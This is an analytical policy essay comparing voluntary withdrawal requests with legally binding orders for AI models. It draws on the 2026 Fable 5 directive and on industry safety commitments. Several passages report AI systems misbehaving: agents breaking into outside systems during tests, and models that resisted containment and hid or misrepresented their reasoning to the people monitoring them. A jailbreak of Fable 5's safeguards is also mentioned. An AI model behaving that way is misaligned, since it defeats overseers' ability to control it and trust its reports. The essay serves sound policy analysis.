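# Voluntary cooperation and binding duties when governments ask AI developers to withdraw a model

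## Withdrawing an AI model and what developers have promised

Withdrawing an AI model means taking a model, a version of it or one of its functions out of use, for some users or for all. Companies routinely withdraw models when they malfunction or when newer ones replace them. Withdrawal becomes a matter of public policy when a government believes a model in use is causing serious harm. The government can then make a withdrawal request, which the developer may refuse without legal penalty. If the government has the authority, it can instead issue a withdrawal order, which binds the developer and carries a penalty for refusal.

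In June 2026 the US government tried something close to both a binding order and a voluntary request. On June 12 it sent an export control directive to Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), and Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A company may not feel free to refuse such a request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the White House's voluntary arrangements are a system of soft compliance, in which a developer has no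 room to refuse once officials decide that a model threatens national security (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

Any comparison of goodwill with legal duty depends on what there is to switch off, and on what developers have already promised.

### Forms of withdrawal

Developers can restrict a model without shutting it down completely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists many ways to do this. A developer can block particular people or groups, by internet address or identity check, or limit access to approved users, such as an emergency service. It can cap the number of prompts a user may send per hour, disable a function such as web browsing or fine-tuning (retraining the model for a customer's own task), or filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus. It can also return to an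 earlier version, although that version may have the same fault and need to be withdrawn too. The more severe options are to close access altogether, cut power to the machines, delete the model, or keep it off the market until an independent reviewer approves its return.

The milder forms matter because a shutdown harms both the developer and the companies that have built products on the model, which break when it disappears. O'Brien and colleagues expect some customers to leave for competitors, and they think an abrupt shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries. In one of their hypothetical cases, people use a model's agents to destabilize a small country's government. The developer brings back an hourly cap on prompts but exempts customers whose work is critical to safety. In another, attackers have found a way past the model's filters. The developer considers keeping access open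 for approved customers, but shuts off all access after deciding that the attackers could hack into those accounts.

Targeting also requires the developer to know who its users are, and often it doesn't. The June 2026 directive covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Stan reported that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so the directive led to a shutdown for all users. An official who asks for a narrow restriction without first checking which users the developer can tell apart may get a much wider one.

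Some models run only inside the company. They have no customers to cut off, but they can still do damage. 高 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Withdrawing such a model means ending the test runs, revoking the access of staff and other software, or shutting down the machines. These steps are fairly simple, but a government may not know the model exists and can't easily check from outside that it has stopped running.

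### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send prompts to those computers and receive answers, but they never hold the model itself. Whoever runs the computers can therefore cut off access immediately for one account, one country or the whole world. This control does not extend to copies held elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access and to take particular care where partner companies can reach the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run.

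The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can run a copy on their own hardware without connecting to the developer, so the developer can't block their access or switch the copy off. Users can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, or pass it on. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

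A request to the developer of an open-weight model can still help. The developer can take down the official download, stop running its own hosted version, hold back the next release, and ask model-sharing sites and cloud companies to remove their copies. It can also publish a warning and a corrected version. These steps slow the model's spread and affect people who use whichever version is easiest to find, which may be most users. If the harm comes from careless use, such as a health app that gives dangerous advice because its model is faulty, a takedown and a warning could end much of it. They will not stop someone who has saved a copy and wants to use it for an attack. Speed matters more than with a hosted model, because every hour the model stays available, people save more copies that no one can recall.

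Even a court order to delete an open-weight model would reach only the developer's own files, not the thousands of copies on other people's computers. Whether withdrawal is voluntary or legally required therefore matters mostly for hosted models. US policy in 2026 also treats the two kinds of model differently. The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August covers only closed models, and government advisers reportedly told companies that they would not seek voluntary testing of open-weight models for the time being.

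### Where the time goes

Response time is the time from the first sign of harm until the model is out of use. It has five steps, and a legal duty affects some much more than others.

1. **Detecting the harm.** The developer of a hosted model can look at its logs. A government mostly sees consequences, and may learn of them from the press, as the developer itself does in one of the invented cases in *Deployment Corrections*. A duty to report incidents would help officials here. A duty to obey withdrawal orders would not.
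2. **Deciding to ask.** Officials have to agree on what the evidence shows and on which of them should act. In August 2026 the White House had not put any single department or official in charge of dealing with AI companies, 高 reported; the National Cyber Director shared the lead with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. A statute could name one office and define the level of harm at which it acts. It could also add consultations and formal findings that make this step longer than a phone call between people who know each other.
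3. **Reaching the right person.** The message has to get to someone with the authority to take a product offline, possibly on a Sunday night. O'Brien and colleagues want one team to own the whole process and suggest a security operations center, a unit that typically works around the clock. A law can require every developer to name such a contact, though a developer can also do so without one.
4. **Settling any legal dispute.** A company that receives a request may worry about customers whose contracts it would break, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the possibility of restrictions into those contracts beforehand. A company that receives an order may challenge the government's authority to issue it. A statute saves the most time here if it obliges the company to comply first and argue afterward. An order on doubtful authority could waste time that a polite request would have saved.
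5. **Making the technical change.** Blocking an account is quick. Moving a hospital to a backup system before its usual one disappears takes longer, and how much longer depends on preparation. A legal duty to rehearse a shutdown and keep a fallback ready would shorten the step. A duty to comply does nothing for a company that has never practiced.

A duty to comply, on its own, mainly reduces delay from legal disputes and from a company's reluctance to stop selling. The other time savings come from reporting and readiness, which a legislature could require separately and a willing developer could promise without any law. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., as Stan reported. It had the models offline that same evening, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), and publicly disputed the government's handling of the matter after the shutdown.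 The last three steps together took hours.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government that is not itself legally enforceable. On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to eight such commitments, the first prominent set for frontier AI in the United States. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

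The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' promises, which are fairly specific about testing. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, for all major public releases of new models within the document's scope. They said the testing would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models' capacity to copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on those releases, including the safety evaluations and the main limitations they found.

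The wording on information sharing is weaker. The companies would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would do this by setting up or joining a forum to develop shared standards, and by engaging closely with governments "as appropriate". They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses and to better protect unreleased model weights. The remaining promises covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on social risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

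None of the eight promises covers what a company does after it finds that a released model is dangerous. The companies did not agree on a level of risk above which they would hold back or remove a model. The promise to share information comes closest, because a government that learns of a problem sooner can ask for help sooner. But a company could refuse every withdrawal request and still keep all eight promises.

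The promises are also narrow in scope. Where they refer to particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others on the market in July 2023. The Biden administration described the promises as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

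The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen organizations signed initially, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They were the seven companies from the White House list and Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. The group is far more international than the White House one, with companies from China, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

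These companies went further than the seven had in 2023. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which risks would make it add safeguards, delay or stop. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company can reduce it, and explain what it would do if it reached them. Each company would test its models "across the AI lifecycle" and consider results from outside evaluators and governments where appropriate. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below its threshold.

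That last promise is the closest either text comes to withdrawal, but its reach depends on what "deploy" means. If it means only launching a model, the promise doesn't cover models already on the market. It seems more likely to include keeping a model available, since the companies also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to "further develop and deploy" models only while the remaining risk stays below the threshold. On that reading, a signatory has promised to take down a released model that crosses a threshold if it cannot fix the problem.

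But the promise depends on the company's own judgment. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the model has crossed it. The promise does not require the company to act on a government's request. If officials believe that a model is doing serious harm and the developer believes that it remains within its limits, the developer can decline without breaking the promise. The thresholds also cover only severe risks. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a great many people might do what most people would consider serious harm without coming near a threshold.

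The text has other gaps that matter for a withdrawal request:

- It contains no deadline for acting and no duty to name a contact whom officials can reach in an emergency.
- It covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model that has been in wide use for two years may have dropped out of scope.
- The government with a recognized role is the "home government", that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The British government, which helped to announce the commitments, was home government to none of the sixteen.
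- Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments take part in assessing their models. A company that answers "not at all" has complied.
- Companies may change their approach later, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

The signatories should give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detail than they publish, "as appropriate". The commitments don't specify what that detail is. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes sharing the expected start and end of a training run, the computing power it will use, the likely capabilities of the model, and the location and owner of the computers. A government with this information would know about a model before its release and where to find the computers, but it would still need the developer's agreement, or a law, to have them switched off.

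### Whether the 2023 commitments still count

The 2023 promises may still formally be in effect. They last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and Congress has passed no such law. However, the text does not specify whose regulations count, and 高 notes that states including California and New York have moved ahead with their own AI safety legislation. A company that wanted to be free of its promise could argue that those state laws had ended it.

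In practice the US government relies on other documents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety testing, which was separate from the commitments. The current arrangement starts with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, in which Trump instructed agencies to design a new voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order's terms, the section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order does not mention the 2023 commitments.

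This framework is about the weeks before release, so the process described in the order does not cover a model that turns out to be harmful six months later. It is hard to know whether the finished version goes further. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete but gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it in September.

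Another pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the pledge as a path toward self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the pledge. Amazon, Inflection AI and Microsoft, which all made the 2023 promises, did not. An American official who wanted Microsoft to withdraw a model could still cite the promises of 2023 and 2024, and perhaps something in the unpublished framework, but not the pledge that the White House now puts forward.

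## The case for voluntary cooperation

A developer that signed the 2023 and 2024 promises can keep them all and still refuse a withdrawal request. Supporters of voluntary cooperation accept this because they think officials' requests can achieve things that orders can't.

The Trump administration is the most powerful of these supporters. In its executive order of June 2, 2026, it promised to secure the country's computer systems by "working collaboratively with the private sector" and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Among developers, Google comes closest to this view. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, has reportedly proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check companies' voluntary safety audits.

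### What officials can do by asking

Before officials can order a developer to withdraw a model, they have to identify a statute that covers it and show that the harm meets the statute's terms, and they often have to follow a set procedure. To make a request, an official only has to phone the developer, describe a worrying report and ask it to take the model down while both sides investigate.

The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 shows how early a government may ask a developer to withdraw a model. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it on June 11. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reports that senior officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The officials were acting on one company's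 findings, and Anthropic knew of no case in which the jailbreak had led to harm.

But the binding directive arrived that Friday evening, so the request saved little time. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had most likely used a type of letter that imposes an export license requirement immediately, without public consultation. A request saves more time when the alternative is a statute that requires hearings or formal findings before anyone can act.

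Governments can also tailor a request to a harm that legislators did not foresee. Export law let the Commerce Department restrict access by nationality, but officials were worried about a flaw in the safeguards, which an American could exploit as easily as anyone else. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

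The request to OpenAI two weeks later produced a much more precise restriction. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, and expected to widen access within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The two sides could agree on this without finding a law that provided for it. But OpenAI had not yet released the model, so it had no existing users to cut off. An equally precise restriction on a popular product would be harder to negotiate.

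A government can also make requests of developers abroad. A British regulator can restrict what a company sells in Britain, but it has much less power over a model that runs in California and causes harm in a third country. It can still ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer's own government may be asking for something else. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A company that receives conflicting requests will probably give priority to the government with more power over it. If British testers see a model late, Britain will also have less evidence to support a request to withdraw it.

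### Reporting problems without fear of punishment

Developers usually know more about their models' faults than any government does. If reporting a fault can lead to a fine or a ban, a company has a reason to report it late or describe it as narrowly as possible. An authority that can't punish companies may therefore learn more about these faults. The June order follows this logic: developers can show the government unreleased models with protection for their trade secrets, and companies can volunteer to work with officials on finding and repairing software flaws.

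Anthropic shared a good deal before it released Fable 5. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it told the government several times about the planned release and officials did not object. The government and the UK's AI Security Institute also helped test the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This is evidence that companies share information under a voluntary system, but not that they would share less under a mandatory one.

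The same episode also shows how easily officials can undermine voluntary cooperation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took part in the calls with Anthropic, and his department then imposed the export controls, so Anthropic was talking to people who could punish it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed Washington in April by warning about the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model on which Fable 5 is based, though Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning. Other developers could reasonably conclude that being frank with officials is risky.

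Amazon's part in the affair is harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy happened to mention the jailbreak on a call about something else, while a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked for feedback. In both accounts, Amazon passed on a safety finding without any legal duty to do so, and within about a day the government had banned foreigners from using the product. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a company in its position might say less next time.

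The argument from candor supports separating the office that receives reports from the office that can punish. It is a weaker argument against giving any office the power to order a withdrawal, because a legislature could protect companies that report early and still let a different agency act when a model is dangerous.

### The US administration's position on regulation

The Trump administration has opposed most AI regulation since taking office in January 2025. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing burdensome rules. 高 reported that in December 2025 the administration told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered excessive and weighed using federal funds to pressure the states.

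By the spring of 2026, the hacking abilities of new models had made officials more willing to intervene, but they disagreed about how far to go. Trump pulled an earlier version of the June order because of concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order he signed kept participation voluntary, though the directive against Anthropic followed ten days later.

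Trump's statements about AI changed during the autumn. On September 14 he described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). By November 9 he was saying the risks were manageable and sounded open to guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

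On November 19, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets disagree about what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust regulations". The difference matters for withdrawal because "globalist regulation" suggests rules agreed between countries, whereas opposition to "robust regulations" could also cover an act of Congress. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) supports the international reading, as does his audience of foreign leaders.

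On either reading, Trump was objecting to standing rules and left room for officials to deal with "bad elements" as they arise. Withdrawal requests fit that position because an administration can ask a company to take a model offline while publicly opposing regulation.

### Why officials may prefer to ask

Some reasons for staying informal serve the public in a crisis, because informal cooperation gets a dangerous model out of use sooner or with less disruption. Others mainly save officials trouble. As the crisis passes, a reason that served the public often comes to serve mainly officials' convenience.

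Voluntary cooperation can keep a dispute out of court, because a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge. Courts do limit informal pressure, but only when someone is willing to sue. Officials had reason to want to avoid court in June, since Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk. The June order also includes a standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. In the first hours of an emergency, avoiding court benefits the public by saving time. A month later, a court may be the only place where a company can get a mistake corrected, and avoiding it then benefits the officials who made the mistake.

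Officials also avoid leaving a public record. Secrecy protects the public when publication would teach attackers how to use a jailbreak that still works, but the White House has withheld much more than that. It has not published its voluntary framework and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials gave the details only to companies that attended a closed meeting on August 4, 高 reported. OpenAI did not name the customers whom the administration had approved for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers would probably gain little from knowing which official makes the decision or how a company can appeal. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to assess models and questioned its basis for acting against Anthropic.

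Governments may also prefer voluntary cooperation because it limits their exposure to compensation claims. A company ordered to stop selling a product might claim for its losses, but its claim would be weaker if it had agreed to stop. This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is only circumstantial, and limiting compensation does nothing to end an emergency sooner.

Passing a law can take Congress years, and a request is better than nothing while a harmful model is running. But officials who can get what they want by asking have less reason to seek legislation afterward. In June Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Lawyers saw the same problem in the June order. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to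 impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much permanent machinery for reviewing models it would create.

The evidence for this last motive is fairly strong, because officials' words and actions in June did not match. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but less than two weeks later an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Voluntary cooperation let the administration exercise much of the power of a licensing agency without asking Congress to create one.

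### Why developers may prefer to be asked

Not all developers favor informal cooperation. OpenAI wants Congress to set national security standards for AI that replace differing state laws. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, suggests that California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models. It opposes overriding state laws unless a federal law is at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have reportedly argued through an open-weight alliance against early restrictions on models themselves.

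The two companies whose models the government restricted in June 2026 both want legislation. OpenAI complied with the administration's request but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default". If developers thought case-by-case requests were clearly better than law, OpenAI should have been pleased with this request, which it had helped negotiate and which caused only a short delay.

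A company can still want clear laws in general and prefer a quiet arrangement when its own product is in trouble, partly because the arrangement leaves it more discretion. Industry lobbied to make even voluntary participation in the June framework less demanding. The rejected May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer knows its customers, so it can use its discretion to help the public by choosing a narrower remedy that spares those who would suffer most from a shutdown, but it can also choose to do nothing.

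A request also lets a developer act without admitting fault. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, and that it limited the release because it was uncertain what people might do with the model in combination with other tools. A formal order would normally include an official finding that the product was dangerous, which investors and people suing the company could quote. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time. The public benefits if a company acts sooner because it doesn't have to admit fault, but is worse off later if customers never learn what was wrong or if other developers leave the same flaw in their models.

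Developers also worry about precedent. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a flaw like the one in Fable 5 would stop almost all new releases by frontier developers. Complying quietly with a single request sets no such standard for the industry, which mostly benefits developers. A bad precedent would hurt the public too, but without any precedent the next company can't tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government will want it withdrawn.

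Informal dealing also favors companies with friends in government. Unlike other technology companies, Anthropic had not courted Trump or hired a "Trump whisperer", according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*. A well-connected company has a reason to prefer requests to rules, because it can hope for gentler requests. The public doesn't benefit from this, because a company's popularity with the government doesn't make its model safer.

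### When the developer disputes the evidence

Voluntary cooperation is weakest when the developer doubts that its model is dangerous and would lose a great deal by withdrawing it. Both conditions held for Fable 5. It had been on the market for only a few days, but Anthropic described it as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Nolan reported that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed for a stock market listing. Nolan judged that export controls threatened the company's existence because its rivals were competing so hard.

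The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials acted reluctantly after he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a quote repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Another source, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

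They also disagree about the danger. Sacks compared the jailbroken model to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Two outside specialists supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. AP's O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, found no risks in the research that other public models didn't also pose. The public evidence favors Anthropic, although Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and neither specialist could rule out that the government held classified evidence.

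A simple comparison shows why requests tend to fail in such cases. Let *C* be what withdrawal would cost the developer, *p* the probability it gives to the model being as dangerous as officials believe, *L* the loss it would suffer in that case (including harm to others, as far as it cares about them), and *R* what it expects to suffer for refusing. It will agree to the request if

*C* < *pL* + *R*

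A developer that doubts the evidence has a low *p*, and *C* is high for a successful product. Unless *L* is enormous, the developer's decision then depends on *R*, what it would lose by refusing. In that case the request works only if the developer fears the government, and to that extent its cooperation is no longer voluntary.

Officials can improve their chances of cooperation without threats. They can raise *p* by showing the developer their evidence and testing the model together, or lower *C* by asking for less, such as a temporary block on certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic, they did neither. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the letter that followed gave no details of the security concern. Supporters of voluntary cooperation rightly argue that officials can make a request on incomplete evidence, but a developer has little reason to accept such a request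 when *C* is high.

Whether the refusal was a failure depends on who was right about the danger. If Fable 5 could do what Sacks described, a seriously dangerous model stayed available for most of Friday because Anthropic would not act, and only a binding order ended the threat. If Anthropic and the outside specialists were right, the company's freedom to refuse protected its customers from a mistaken shutdown for a few hours, until the order imposed it. A voluntary system protects people from official mistakes, but it has nobody to decide whether the officials are mistaken.

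Cooperation achieved more once the order was in force. IAPP reported that Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the company's work had "yielded significant progress", and the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, which Anthropic had sold as the safer version, stayed offline. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). By then Fable 5 had been unavailable for more than two weeks. The two sides had worked together to end the dispute, but Anthropic was negotiating to get its products back.

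OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, just after the government had shut down a rival's two best models, so its agreement is weak evidence for goodwill. The person who spoke of de facto licensing told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The think tank CEPA similarly argued that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought caution was sensible or because it had seen the consequences of refusing, and its compliance would have looked the same either way.

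## The case for a legal duty to comply

If developers agree to withdrawal requests mainly because they fear the government, those requests are already coercive but have no written rules. Supporters of a statutory duty want the law to specify which office can demand a withdrawal, on what grounds, and the penalty for refusing. Their main argument, which doesn't assume that developers are reckless, is that a company has the most to lose by helping in the cases where the government most needs its help.

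### Goodwill under competition

A model with hundreds of millions of users can do much more harm than one with few users, and its developer may lose a large part of its income by withdrawing it. Voluntary cooperation is therefore least reliable when a government has the most reason to ask for a withdrawal.

Competition puts further strain on voluntary cooperation. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described an opposing effect, in which recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Even if this works as well as Amodei believes, it takes months of hiring, while a company may have only an afternoon to respond to a withdrawal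 request.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is mixed evidence on whether a legal duty is needed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post about the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, concluded that Anthropic would not slow development unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down alone, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

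So a developer can hold back while its rivals carry on, but the delay and the pause both involved models that had no paying customers yet. When a company withdraws a product already on sale, its users can move to a competitor the same day, and some won't come back.

A legal duty would not remove that disadvantage, because an order to one company would still send its customers to competitors. But it could make officials treat the same flaw the same way in every company's models. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the June directive took one company's models off the market and left an equally risky rival on sale. Under a statute that defined the hazard, officials would have had to act against both or explain why they hadn't.

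Companies can also rewrite their promises. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Developers have revised their safety frameworks before, and their owners and boards change too. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore defend an expensive withdrawal, but the balancing requirement doesn't specify how much expense is acceptable. Under a binding order, they would have much less to explain to stockholders.

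### What employees told Axios

Some of the people who build these models doubt that voluntary cooperation will last. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, some would keep the best models inside the company, and others would stop training new ones.

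Employees who know what a release would involve also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Several said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

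The sources are anonymous, and their fear about executives is a prediction. Anthropic's announcement of its pause and training delay, six days after the article appeared, partly contradicts it. OpenAI's record is less reassuring. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times had reported in September that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

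The employees were also talking about unreleased models, which officials may not know about. A duty to obey withdrawal orders is useless for such a model unless the law also gives officials a way to learn that it exists.

### Who may ask and who must answer

The White House pledge of September 2026, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, shows a limit of self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor tests whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed. This is a serious system of control, and better than many companies have, but the company's own board still makes the final decision. None of the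 four layers gives an official the right to demand a withdrawal. Basu reported that Amodei, who signed the pledge, told reporters it was only "a start".

A statute could settle before an emergency which office may issue orders and who at each developer must answer, and it could require the office to describe the hazard in writing. In June, the government and Anthropic dealt with each other by phone and later disagreed about what officials had asked for. A written demand would have helped both sides by showing what the government wanted and when. Knowing which office could bind it would also have protected Anthropic, because the company could have treated a call from any other official as a request.

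### What a refusal would have to cost

A legal duty works by raising *R*, what a developer expects to suffer for refusing, above *C*, the cost of withdrawal. Each has two main parts:

*C* = *dV* + *K*

*R* = *qF* + *S*

Here *V* is the revenue the developer loses for each day of withdrawal, *d* is the number of days, and *K* is what customers claim from it for broken contracts. *F* is the penalty for refusing, *q* is the probability that the developer ends up paying it, and *S* is the damage to its reputation. The developer complies if

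*qF* + *S* > *dV* + *K*

With a simple request, *F* is zero.

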